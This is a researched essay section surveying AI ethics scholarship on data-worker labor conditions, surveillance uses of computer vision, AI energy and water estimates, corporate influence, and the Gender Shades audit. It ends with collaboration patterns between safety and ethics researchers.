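Outsiders have trouble studying data work because many workers have signed confidentiality agreements and fear for their jobs. The Data Workers' Inquiry tries to get around this by paying workers to investigate their own workplaces. Miceli, Dinika and colleagues describe the project in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research*. Between 2023 and 2025 they engaged 25 workers from ten countries, who chose their own questions and produced 21 works, including reports, podcasts, comics and documentaries. Their subjects include wage theft, the exploitation of migrants and the psychological toll of the work.

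The organizers recruited only people already involved in organizing workers, partly because such people know how to handle the risks. That was probably sensible, but it means nobody can use the 21 works to estimate how common any abuse is. They are better evidence of what can happen and how. The organizing team includes Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna, two of the scholars who reply most forcefully to safety writers, so when they say their field studies labor, they are describing their own research.

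The most recent of these studies is *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), a survey that Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues carried out with the African Content Moderators Union and presented at FAccT in June 2026. Five of the eight authors belong to the union and used to work as moderators or data labelers. The union sent a questionnaire through its network and received 81 replies, nearly all from content moderators, who screen social media posts. Their decisions also serve as training data for automatic filters.

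Every question was optional, so the number of respondents varies. Of 61 people, 27 had contracts for more than eight hours a day, but 38 of 62 said they worked that long. Of the 58 who answered about pay, 47 earned $500 a month or less, compared with average earnings of $590 in Kenya. The paper gives 42 rather than 47, apparently because it omits the five people who earned less than $100. Of 63 people, 54 reported high emotional stress and 52 feared reprisals if they spoke up.

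Pidoux and colleagues rightly call the survey exploratory. Only 14 of the 81 respondents still had a job when they replied, almost everyone who gave a location lived in Kenya, and 48 of the 68 who named an employer had worked for the outsourcing company Sama. People dismissed by a company are likely to think worse of it than those who stayed. The survey is decent evidence about former moderators in Kenya but weak evidence about the rest of Africa.

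Their map of the industry warrants more caution. They say it covers 17 firms operating in 43 African countries, but only ten of the 17 currently have operations in Africa. They also list one outsourcing firm, Africashore, as having 3,047,956 employees, which is almost certainly a mistake, since it would make the firm a bigger employer than Walmart.

Pidoux and colleagues also describe a Time magazine investigation in which reporters found that Sama's Kenyan staff earned less than two dollars an hour for classifying disturbing content to train ChatGPT's systems. People who dismiss ethicists' concerns about rude chatbots may not know that making a chatbot polite has involved paying workers to read the most offensive kinds of text it might produce. Research on offensive outputs therefore overlaps with research on labor, and the description "AI ethicists worry about offensive text" leaves out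 the concern about working conditions.

### From vision research to surveillance patents

Data workers sometimes carry out surveillance themselves. Tubaro and colleagues describe workers on the outskirts of Antananarivo, the capital of Madagascar, who watched footage from French shops and raised the alarm. The shops' "smart" cameras were supposed to detect shoplifters automatically.

The largest study of AI and surveillance, *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), examines research in computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images and video. Critics have long said that this research feeds mass surveillance. Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues tested the claim by linking more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference, from 1990 to 2020, to more than 23,000 patents that cite them. Nature published the study in 2025.

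They began by reading a sample closely. A team of six took 100 papers and, for each, a patent that cited it, and noted what kind of data the technology was meant to extract. Of these 200 documents, 176 dealt with data about people, and 136 of those were specifically about human bodies or body parts, such as faces. Only two were exclusively about something nonhuman. The other 22 used general words like "objects" without saying whether these included people. The published study gives the shares separately, as 90 percent of the papers and 86 percent of the patents, according to the journal's press release, reproduced in Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*

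They then searched the whole collection by computer for patents containing words that indicate surveillance. In the 1990s, half of the 664 papers that led to a patent led to at least one surveillance patent. In the 2010s, 79 percent of 2,327 did. The number of papers leading to surveillance patents therefore rose more than fivefold, from about 330 to about 1,840. Much of that increase reflects the growth of the field, because the number would have risen three and a half times even if the share had stayed at half.

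Kalluri and colleagues also checked whether a few institutions were responsible. For 74 percent of institutions and 83 percent of countries with at least ten patented papers, most of those papers led to surveillance patents. The United States and China produced the most. Kalluri and colleagues also noticed evasive wording. In one paper, for example, the researchers said they would use "objects" to mean both things and human body parts.

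The definition of surveillance is the weak point because it includes "gathering, extracting, or attending to data connectable to other persons". By that standard, a driverless car that detects a pedestrian so it can brake is extracting data about a human body, just like a police camera that detects a protester. The word search can also overcount, because patent applicants like to list every conceivable use of an invention. A patent for a parking sensor might qualify because its last page mentions security monitoring. The more patents cite a paper, the more likely it is that at least one contains a search word.

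The policy think tank CSET defined surveillance research more narrowly in *Surveillance in the CV Literature*. Its analysts counted English-language papers from 2015 to 2019 on tasks such as facial recognition, which someone could use to watch individuals or groups. They stressed that only a small part of computer vision may be relevant to any particular concern, and that companies often use these algorithms harmlessly, for example to tag friends in photos. They also noted that publication counts leave out classified work and unpublished industry research. The patent study has the same gap, since an intelligence agency has little reason to patent its methods.

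So the share of vision research that helps people spy on each other is probably well below 90 percent. Most of the sampled work was about analyzing people, and that finding should hold under a stricter definition, though anyone might have expected more work on crops, machine parts or galaxies.

This study is part of AI ethics, even though it appeared in a general science journal. Most of its six authors are computer scientists. One of them, Pratyusha Kalluri, wrote the 2020 article urging people to ask how AI shifts power, and another, Abeba Birhane, led the study of 526 FAccT and AIES papers. Kalluri was funded partly by a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a leading funder of AI safety research.

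Safety writers mention surveillance less than any other disputed subject, and leaving it out may weaken their own arguments. One catastrophe 80,000 Hours warns about is a small group using AI to seize power. Such a group would need to find and watch its opponents, and surveillance researchers have already investigated who is building the tools to do that.

### How people measure AI's energy use

Emma Strubell and two colleagues started the modern debate in 2019 with a paper at a language-processing conference. They estimated the carbon dioxide emissions from training several language models. Their estimate for one of the smaller training runs was 26 pounds. The highest was 626,155 pounds, or 284 metric tons, for neural architecture search, a procedure in which a program tries many model designs to find the best one. That is about five times what a car emits in its lifetime, including its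 fuel.

Bender, Gebru and their co-authors used the 284-ton figure in "Stochastic Parrots" at FAccT in 2021, and pointed out that large language models mainly benefit people who are already well off, while climate change hurts poorer people first. They asked whether it is fair for residents of the Maldives or flood victims in Sudan to suffer the environmental effects of ever larger English models when nobody is building comparable ones in their languages. They wanted researchers to report their energy use and to weigh the environmental impact before training.

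This argument is about who benefits from the emissions and who is harmed by them, so it doesn't depend on the exact amount. But it would be much weaker if the emissions were trivial, and the figure cited was for an unusual procedure.

*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which Strubell co-authored, corrects the popular version of her "five cars" estimate. It describes how one of the original authors tweeted a table containing the estimate and news outlets picked it up, after which readers came to believe that training any AI model emits that much. The estimate was far too high for a typical model in 2019, but it is too low for the largest recent ones. Meta reports emissions of 11,390 tons for its Llama 3 family, 40 times the original estimate.

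Luccioni and colleagues also traced the claim that a ChatGPT request uses 3 watt-hours, ten times as much as a Google search. In 2023 the chairman of Google's parent company told Reuters that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a search. He was talking about cost rather than energy, and not about ChatGPT, but someone combined his remark with a 2009 Google blog post's figure for the energy used by a search. Of 100 news articles found by searching for ChatGPT's energy consumption, 53 repeated the claim.

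They blame the companies' secrecy for much of this. Among 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025, the share whose developers published energy or emissions figures peaked at 10 percent in 2022 and then fell. In May 2025, 84 percent of the text handled by OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, went through models with no usable environmental data.

Meanwhile, researchers had turned from measuring the energy used to train models to measuring the energy used to run them. In *Power Hungry Processing*, presented at FAccT in 2024, Sasha Luccioni, Yacine Jernite and Strubell found that general-purpose generative models use much more energy to answer requests than models built for a single task.

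Google published its own measurements in August 2025. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, put the energy for the median text prompt to the company's Gemini assistant at 0.24 watt-hours, about the same as nine seconds of television. They added up four things:

- the AI chips that process the prompt;
- the ordinary processors and memory in the same machines;
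- spare machines that stand idle in case demand jumps;
- cooling, power conversion and other overhead in the data center.

A narrower method that mostly counts the active chips gives 0.10 watt-hours for the same prompt. Elsworth and colleagues leave out training, the networks outside Google's data centers, and the user's own phone or laptop. They all work at Google, which benefits from a low number but is also the only organization that can measure these machines directly. They published their method, so others can at least criticize the figure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a similar figure of 0.34 watt-hours for the average ChatGPT prompt but didn't explain what it covers.

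### From one query to a year

People disagree about AI's energy use partly because a tiny amount per query can add up to a large amount per year. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) reports that people were sending more than 2.5 billion queries a day by July 2025, and cites an independent estimate of 0.3 watt-hours per query. At those rates, queries use 750 megawatt-hours a day, or about 274 gigawatt-hours a year. That is enough for roughly 26,000 American homes if each uses 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year.

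The result depends heavily on the energy per query:

| Assumption | Average per query | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| Google's median text prompt | 0.24 Wh | 219 GWh |
| Independent estimate for ChatGPT | 0.3 Wh | 274 GWh |
| Altman's figure | 0.34 Wh | 310 GWh |
| The figure popular with journalists | 3 Wh | 2,738 GWh |
| 0.3 Wh, but 1 query in 100 is for a short video | 1.45 Wh | 1,320 GWh |

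Total energy use is the number of queries multiplied by the energy each one uses. Published estimates of the energy per query differ by a factor of ten, according to *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025), while estimates of the number of queries differ by less. One reason the per-query estimates vary is that researchers outside the companies often test a model on a machine that handles few requests at once, which makes each request appear to use more energy than it does in a busy data center.

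The last row of the table shows why a median is a poor basis for a total. Generating a six-second video takes about 115 watt-hours. If one query in a hundred asked for such a video and the rest used 0.3 watt-hours, the median would still be 0.3, but the average would be almost five times as high. Long answers have a similar but smaller effect. Google's figure is useful to a person deciding whether to worry about asking Gemini for a recipe, but not to a government planning how many power stations to build, particularly as people now give models much longer tasks than they did in 2025.

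Greater efficiency may not reduce total energy use either. Elsworth and colleagues say that the energy for a median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in one year, but if this efficiency leads people to send 66 times as many prompts, total consumption doubles. *Expert Assessment* (2025) calls this a direct rebound effect. In an indirect one, people spend the time or money they save on something else that uses resources. Both are plausible, but *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a literature review, describes research on such wider effects as limited and mostly conceptual.

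Leaving environmental impact out of a description of AI ethics is therefore a different sort of omission from leaving out data work. Researchers have established a lot about how to measure energy use and how often people get it wrong, but less about how much harm that energy use does overall. Few of the safety arguments quoted earlier would change if yearly energy use were ten times higher. Some ethicists have corrected alarming numbers rather than just repeating them.

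### The water figures in "Empire of AI"

Karen Hao, a journalist, published the bestseller *Empire of AI* in 2025. One chapter follows residents of Cerrillos, a municipality in Santiago, Chile, who resisted Google's plan to build a data center. Hao wrote that the data center could use more than a thousand times as much water as the municipality's population of about 88,000.

In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (2025), Andy Masley showed that the book's water figures couldn't be right, because they implied that each resident used less than a fifth of a liter a day for all purposes, which isn't enough to drink. He suspected that someone had confused liters with cubic meters, which are a thousand times larger.

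In December 2025 Hao (2025) confirmed the error and traced it to a Chilean government document with the wrong units. Google had told the authorities that the data center could use 169 liters per second, or about 5.33 billion liters a year. Residents used 5.10 billion liters in 2019, not 5.10 million. The corrected ratio is 1.045, and the book now says the data center could use more water than all the residents together.

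Masley thinks even this is misleading. The 169 liters per second is the most Google would have been allowed to draw, and companies usually ask for enough to cover the hottest day with every server running. A Google site in Oregon with the same limit used about a fifth of it. From this, he estimated that the Chilean data center would use 0.22 times as much water as the residents, and he called the original claim 4,500 times too high.

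Hao declined to apply such a discount, arguing that scientists haven't agreed on one and that companies can ask for more water later. Amazon, for example, sought a 48 percent increase for three data centers in Spain, citing hotter weather. Both positions are defensible. "Could use" is accurate for a maximum, though many readers will take it as a forecast, and Masley's estimate relies on a single site in another climate. The factor of a thousand was the only undisputed error, and the remaining factor of four or five depends on whether one discounts the permitted maximum.

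Hao's second correction was about AI's water use worldwide. She had written that AI could consume between 1.1 and 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. Masley pointed out that in the study she cited, from the University of California, Riverside, this was the estimate for water *withdrawn*. Power plants, for example, return most of the water they take from a river. The study's estimate for water consumed, meaning water that evaporates or otherwise isn't returned, was only about a tenth as large. Hao changed "consume" to "use" and explained that the total includes water for generating electricity.

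Most water figures depend on what is counted. Researchers usually distinguish water used for cooling servers, generating their electricity, and manufacturing chips and buildings, as a brief from Bowdoin College explains. Elsworth and colleagues count only cooling and arrive at 0.26 milliliters for a median Gemini prompt. The French company Mistral, which commissioned a life-cycle assessment, reports 45 milliliters for a typical response, more than 170 times as much. Most of the gap may come from what each company counted, so the figures don't show that one model uses water more efficiently than the other.

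The dispute is relevant to the omission claim because Undark (2025) describes Masley as the head of an effective altruism organization in Washington, D.C., and that movement has supplied many safety researchers. He studied environmental cost in detail and found a serious error that reviewers had missed. Hao thanked him and corrected it, and he then praised her for doing so. He stayed with the subject, and in July 2026 the host of a Carnegie Endowment podcast introduced him as the most influential debunker of myths about data centers (Bateman and Masley, 2026).

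Ethics scholars might not find this very reassuring, because Masley engaged with the subject mainly to argue that people exaggerate it. In an earlier post, quoted by Willison (2025), he called the water issue "fake" because all US data centers consumed only about 0.2 percent of the country's fresh water in 2023. That is a good reply to the claim that AI is draining the nation's reservoirs, but it doesn't address the concerns of a town in a drought where a very large data center is about to start using water. He was also criticizing a journalist, not academic research.

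Still, correcting exaggerated figures doesn't make someone an opponent of AI ethics. Luccioni and colleagues had corrected such figures five months before Masley, in more detail and with equal impatience toward the press. They want companies to publish the data that would make guesswork unnecessary, while Masley mainly argues that data centers aren't especially resource-intensive. One writer's work can't show how much attention safety researchers in general pay to the environment, but it does disprove the claim that everyone in AI safety circles ignores it.

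### Where this research appears

The table shows who did the main studies and where they published them.

| Study | Subject | Authors | Place of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and Suri, *Ghost Work* | Labor | Anthropologist and computational social scientist | Book |
| Miceli and Posada | Labor | Researchers at DAIR and universities | Computer-supported cooperative work conference (CSCW) |
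| Tubaro and colleagues | Labor | Mostly sociologists | New Political Economy |
| Miceli and colleagues | Labor | AI ethics researchers and a data worker | AIES, 2025 |
| Pidoux and colleagues | Labor | Academics and union members | FAccT, 2026 |
| Kalluri and colleagues | Surveillance | Computer scientists, several known for AI ethics | Nature |
| CSET | Surveillance | Policy analysts | Think-tank report |
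| Strubell and colleagues, 2019 | Environment | Computer scientists | Language-processing conference |
| "Stochastic Parrots" | Environment, among others | Linguists and AI ethics researchers | FAccT, 2021 |
| *Power Hungry Processing* | Environment | Computer scientists | FAccT, 2024 |
| Luccioni and colleagues | Environment | Mostly researchers at technology companies | Preprint |
| Elsworth and colleagues | Environment | Google staff | Company paper |
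| Hao, *Empire of AI* | Environment, among others | Journalist | Book |

Only four of the thirteen appeared at FAccT or AIES. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's count can't include the 2026 survey and may not include the AIES paper on the Data Workers' Inquiry, so only two of the thirteen are almost certainly in it.

Whether the other nine belong to AI ethics depends on how the field is defined. Tubaro and colleagues cite economic sociologists and published in a journal of political economy, and Google's engineers would probably describe their paper as computer science. If every critical or careful study of AI's effects counts as AI ethics, the field is broad by definition, and the ethics scholars' reply proves little. But Miceli, Birhane and Luccioni clearly do belong to the field, since all three have published at FAccT or AIES as well as elsewhere, and ethics scholars can fairly claim that work.

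The thirteen studies are a selection of prominent ones, so the proportion doesn't estimate how much research on these subjects is missing from the conference counts. A better method would be to take every researcher with a FAccT or AIES paper on labor, surveillance or the environment, list everything else they have published on AI, and do the same for researchers with fairness papers at those conferences. If the first group publishes far more elsewhere than the second, the conference counts understate these subjects. If both groups publish elsewhere at the same rate, the few percent may be about right.

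## Research on corporate power and accountability

Research on corporate power consists mostly of case studies and arguments, with few measurements. Accountability research has clearer results, and one of the clearest comes from a bias audit. Two researchers measured how often commercial face-analysis programs got people's gender wrong, and they named the companies. All three companies soon released better versions. The label "bias research" doesn't show that work like this is meant to hold companies accountable, though it is easy to exaggerate how many bias papers have that purpose.

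### Company influence at FAccT

Some ethics scholars think companies have too much influence over the field's main conference, FAccT. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, noted that its sponsors in 2021 included Google DeepMind, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with several foundations. At least nine members of its steering committee listed a technology company as their affiliation, and nobody on its executive committee came from a civil rights or activist group. These facts show only that companies had the opportunity to influence the conference.

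Their main example is a 2021 FAccT paper about Pymetrics, which sells software for screening job applicants. Applicants do tasks similar to IQ tests, and a model scores how closely they resemble the employer's successful staff. A team led by Christo Wilson at Northeastern University checked the software against the four-fifths rule in American employment guidelines and found that it passed. Under this rule, if the software selects 50 of every 100 men, for example, it must select at least 40 of every 100 women.

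Pymetrics funded the research and set its scope, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. Wilson sat on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper. Pymetrics later advertised its software as "independently audited". Wilson and his co-authors disclosed the funding and the restrictions in the published paper, and stated that company staff hadn't altered the audit's methods or results. But the reviewers may not have known any of this, because FAccT kept submissions anonymous and didn't require full funding disclosure during review.

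Young and colleagues object that nobody asked whether the four-fifths rule is a good enough definition of fairness, or whether such software mainly shields employers from discrimination claims. They don't claim that the audit's numbers are wrong, but they doubt that anyone would have submitted the paper if the software had failed. Reviews have found that company-funded drug trials tend to favor the funder, so the suspicion is reasonable, but a single audit can't show that company-funded AI research has the same tendency.

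A much larger study gives the capture argument mixed support. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, examined almost 11,000 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. Collaborations between universities and companies were growing, and researchers rarely disclosed conflicts of interest. But industry papers did no worse than academic ones at considering social impact. Company money evidently doesn't stop researchers from writing about society, though it is much safer for employees to mention social impact in general terms than to criticize their employer's product.

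The best-known example of such criticism is "Stochastic Parrots". According to Young and colleagues, Google tried to censor the paper because it criticized the company's business. Gebru, who worked there, lost her job in the dispute. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned.

FAccT did publish this criticism of itself, and in 2022 it began attaching funding disclosures to individual papers. Young and colleagues wanted further changes, including a registry of research funding for the whole field and a conference where advocates and activists might even be the majority.

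### Capture beyond one conference

In "The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research", a 2022 FAccT paper, Birhane, Kalluri and four colleagues studied 100 of the most cited papers from machine learning's two most prestigious long-running conferences, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from a decade later. They marked every value praised or displayed in more than 3,500 sentences, as Birhane explains in her doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022).

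"The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research" (2022) examined 100 highly cited machine learning papers from 2008–09 and 2018–19. Performance, efficiency and novelty were among the most common values in them. Only 15 percent of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1 percent discussed possible harm. The papers' ties to technology companies and elite universities grew closer over the decade.

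Birhane and her colleagues also concluded that researchers define these values in ways that help to concentrate power, though this is an interpretation rather than a count. If good performance means a high score on an enormous dataset, the companies with the most computers have an advantage. But efficiency could help small universities as well as large companies, since cheaper methods make research more affordable. The readers agreed less than those in the study of 526 ethics papers (a kappa of 0.61, compared with more than 0.9), probably because it is harder to judge which value a sentence expresses than whether a paper names the people harmed.

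The study doesn't show that company money caused the values, either. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) describes a way to automate this kind of labeling and lists comparing values with funding sources as future work.

In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) argues that AI advanced in the 2010s mainly because a few companies had accumulated huge amounts of data and computing power, and less because of scientific breakthroughs. Academics who want to study modern AI therefore depend on those companies, which puts critics in a "treacherous position". A laboratory that needs a company's computers may avoid a topic without anyone telling it to. One respondent to the questionnaire by Laufer and colleagues similarly said that, for company researchers, some questions "are not asked or are difficult to ask".

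Whittaker's piece is an essay, and its history is open to dispute. New methods also mattered, above all the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But researchers at Google invented the transformer, which lends some support to Whittaker's point about who leads the research.

The AI Now Institute, which she co-founded, has since extended the argument from research to the economy and government. In *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), the institute's researchers argue that companies gain power over people by building AI into workplaces and public services. According to a summary by the Digital Government Hub, they also think that talk of artificial general intelligence and of a race between nations distracts from this. They wrote the report partly to give organizers and policymakers a strategy, so it is better evidence of what they believe than of how much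 power the companies have. *Capital and CHI* (2025), which covers corporate capture of human-computer interaction research, is mainly theoretical.

So a safety writer who leaves out corporate power leaves out a real body of scholarship, but not many established numbers.

### The Gender Shades audit

*Gender Shades* is the standard example of a bias metric that put pressure on companies. In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify people in photographs as male or female. About 80 percent or more of the people in existing test collections had lighter skin, so the researchers gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into a lighter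 and a darker half.

The first four columns of figures in the table are from this audit. The last is from a follow-up in August 2018, which added two more companies.

| Company | Darker women, 2017 | Darker men, 2017 | Lighter women, 2017 | Lighter men, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 4.1% |
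| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4% |

A single accuracy figure would have hidden the disparity. Microsoft's program classified 93.7 percent of all the faces correctly. But darker-skinned women made up 21 percent of the collection and at least 61 percent of each program's errors. The African portraits tended to be of lower quality than the European ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison using only the South African parliament, whose portraits were comparable in resolution to the European ones and included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. Error rates were still highest for darker-skinned women.

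"Gender Shades" was concerned with surveillance from the start. It noted that at least 117 million Americans were in police face recognition networks, and said that accuracy needs monitoring to keep "vendors and law enforcement accountable to the public". The programs it tested don't identify suspects, however, so their error rates aren't direct evidence of wrongful arrests. The paper defined accountability narrowly, as reporting performance for each group and working to close the gaps. It acknowledged that consent and redress matter too, but left them aside.

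### How the companies responded

The researchers borrowed a procedure from computer security, where people who find a flaw give the manufacturer time to fix it before they publish. They sent all three companies the paper with the company names removed on 19 December 2017, and published the names in February 2018. Naming rivals together put more pressure on each of them, because none wanted to be the only one that hadn't improved.

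IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the paper, and Microsoft and Face++ did so after about 190 days. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) then repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* and found that the three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, did about as badly in 2018 as the other three had in 2017.

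This suggests being named led the companies to improve, but doesn't prove it. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they could have been improving just as quickly from a worse start. The named companies might also have become better at formal portraits in particular, although they didn't have the test photographs.

IBM's figures show why it matters who measures error rates. The company reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, counting only the faces that its program classified with at least 99 percent confidence. The follow-up audit found an error rate of 17 percent.

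IBM also built a more varied collection of faces from photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr without knowing they might be used in face recognition research. Powles and Nissenbaum had warned about this sort of remedy.

Campaigners wanted to restrict face recognition as well as make it more accurate. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) cited *Gender Shades* in a letter from Amazon shareholders who wanted the company to stop selling face recognition to the police, and then-Senator Kamala Harris cited it in letters to federal agencies. In June 2020, during nationwide protests about racism, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to the police until there was a federal law. The protests probably explain the timing better than a two-year-old audit, but the audit had given campaigners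 figures about named products.

### Police use since 2020

Congress still hasn't passed such a law. In 2020, legislators proposed a moratorium on federal use of the technology, and five members of Congress reintroduced one on 25 September 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*). Federal agencies would need explicit permission from Congress to use biometric surveillance (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). The ACLU filed two lawsuits in 2026 on behalf of people arrested after false matches, one in Maryland and one in Florida (Mills, 2026). Janoski (2026) reported in *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software* that New Jersey legislators who want safeguards were still trying to find out how the police use the technology.

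Britain provides a better-documented example of what can follow a failed test. Police there compare photographs of suspects with more than 19 million custody pictures in the Police National Database. The Home Office, the ministry that provides the system, had the National Physical Laboratory test it. At a lower setting, the false match rate was 0.04 percent for white people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. For Black women it was 9.9 percent. If the police searched for people who weren't in the database, the system would wrongly match 4 of every 10,000 white people and 990 of every 10,000 Black women.

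Police leaders learned of the bias in September 2024, according to the news site DESIblitz, but the Home Office didn't publish the findings until December 2025. Liberty Investigates reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that, in the meantime, police forces persuaded their leaders to drop a measure that reduced the bias. The forces had complained that the more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

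The national data protection regulator had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police, but learned of the bias only a week before its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (Information Commissioner's Office, 2025). The error rates were as alarming as any in *Gender Shades*, but for more than a year hardly anyone outside the police and the Home Office could use them to demand change.

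The government announced new rules in November 2026, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). It plans to require independent bias tests and create a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a police force from using the technology. Parliament hasn't yet passed any of this into law. By 2027, police leaders will have known about the existing algorithm's bias for more than two years. The Home Office said that a new algorithm, which it describes as free of bias, would be available to police forces from that year.

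In the same announcement, the Home Office said it was paying to triple the number of vans with live face recognition cameras, so the government is expanding the surveillance while correcting the bias. The correction still helps people whom the old system would have wrongly matched, and the government credits face recognition with thousands of arrests. But error rates alone don't determine how much of this surveillance a country should have.

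The promises that American companies made in 2020 have little bearing on British police, because the systems in the published British tests come from other suppliers, including Idemia and Corsight. Neither *Gender Shades* nor its follow-up covered either company.

### Who audits, and what a failure leads to

Raji and colleagues distinguished internal from external audits in 2020. As Young and colleagues summarize it, a company's employees or contractors carry out an internal audit, while an external auditor has no privileged access to the system and no formal association with its producer.

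The three tests described above don't fit these definitions neatly:

| | *Gender Shades* | Pymetrics | Police National Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Two researchers, one of them at Microsoft | University team, with company staff as co-authors | National Physical Laboratory |
| Who commissioned it | Nobody | Pymetrics | Home Office |
| Result | Large gaps in error rates | Passed the four-fifths rule | Large gaps in false match rates |
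| What followed | New versions in about six months or less | Advertising | Forces had a fix reversed, with a replacement due from 2027 |

Pymetrics let the auditors see its source code, so the audit wasn't external, even though the company called it independent. The police test was also arguably closer to an internal audit, since the laboratory was working for the system's provider. Even *Gender Shades* only partly qualifies as an external audit, because Gebru was at Microsoft Research when the paper appeared and Microsoft was one of the three companies it tested. She helped publish results that embarrassed her employer, which shows that company researchers can sometimes do critical work.

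Auditors usually give up some independence to get access to a company's systems. Those the company lets in can look for the cause of a fault, but the company may decide which faults they look for and who learns about them. Outsiders can choose their own questions and publish the answers, but they see only a program's output, and they may break the company's terms of service by testing it.

Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini surveyed 152 people involved in AI auditing for "Who Audits the Auditors?", presented at FAccT in June 2022. The Algorithmic Justice League, the advocacy group Buolamwini founded, said that AI audits had become popular but "remain poorly defined". Without agreed standards, it is hard for customers to know what it means when a company says it has passed an audit. The paper recommended that the law require independent audits against clear standards,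 and that auditors disclose the main findings.

None of these three audits legally forced anyone to fix the product. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ acted under public pressure, and British police forces got a remedy withdrawn without the public knowing. The AI Now Institute credits outside audits with being "pivotal in galvanizing advocacy", which is a real achievement, but the outcome then depends on who campaigns hardest.

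Safety writers who leave accountability out of their descriptions of AI ethics omit research they need for their own proposals. Brauner and Chan called for independent audits of AI systems, as did the signatories of the pause letter. Anyone who drafts an audit requirement has to decide who pays the auditors, who chooses the standard and what a company must do if it fails an audit.

### Bias papers that hold nobody to account

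*Gender Shades* tested products on sale, named the companies and arranged for a follow-up check. Much fairness research does none of these things. Many FAccT papers tested methods on old public datasets such as Adult Income, whose census records date from 1994. A researcher who makes predictions from such records fairer may have invented a useful method, but has no company to send the results to.

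Ethics scholars have themselves criticized papers that used the COMPAS data but ignored the courts, so they can't cite *Gender Shades* as proof that measuring bias always challenges power. In the largest count, fewer than one paper in ten had the audit label, and some audits, like the one of Pymetrics, may help a company more than they restrain it.

However, the counts understate accountability work. If each paper gets only one topic, *Gender Shades* goes under bias, although it also warned about police surveillance and was meant to change how companies behave. Counting similar papers would require checking which fairness papers test a system in use and name an organization that could fix it.

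Papers on old datasets can still matter. A bank might adopt a method that a researcher first tried on the German Credit dataset, and its customers would benefit, but the paper doesn't put pressure on the bank to adopt it.

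## Whether safety researchers meet this work

Misdescribing AI ethics is a separate fault from not knowing or using its research. A safety researcher could describe the field accurately from a textbook summary without ever opening a FAccT paper, or read FAccT papers every year and still sum them up in one rude sentence. Whether safety researchers know and use the research is easier to test than whether they describe it fairly, because papers' authors, topics and citations are on record.

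Safety and ethics papers rarely discuss each other's research, and ethics papers do so slightly less often. Safety writers have begun to write seriously about labor and power, though mostly with help from economists and historians.

### Who writes papers together

The largest study of collaboration is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model remove the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. They classified the 2,874 papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, the 2,959 that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the 609 that matched both as mixed.

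They then measured homophily, the share of collaborations that are between people of the same group. Suppose that out of ten collaborations, five are between two safety researchers, three are between two ethics researchers, and two are mixed. Homophily is 8 out of 10, or 80 percent. It is lower for each group separately because the two mixed collaborations count against both. Seven collaborations involve a safety researcher and five of those are within the group, which is 71 percent. For ethics it is three out of five, or 60 percent.

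Whether 80 percent is high depends on what chance would produce. Safety researchers fill 12 of the 20 places in these ten pairs, so if people paired up at random, about 52 percent of the pairs would match (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

In the real network, homophily was 83.1 percent overall, 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics. The same calculation gives about 51 percent by chance, so researchers mostly stay within their own group.

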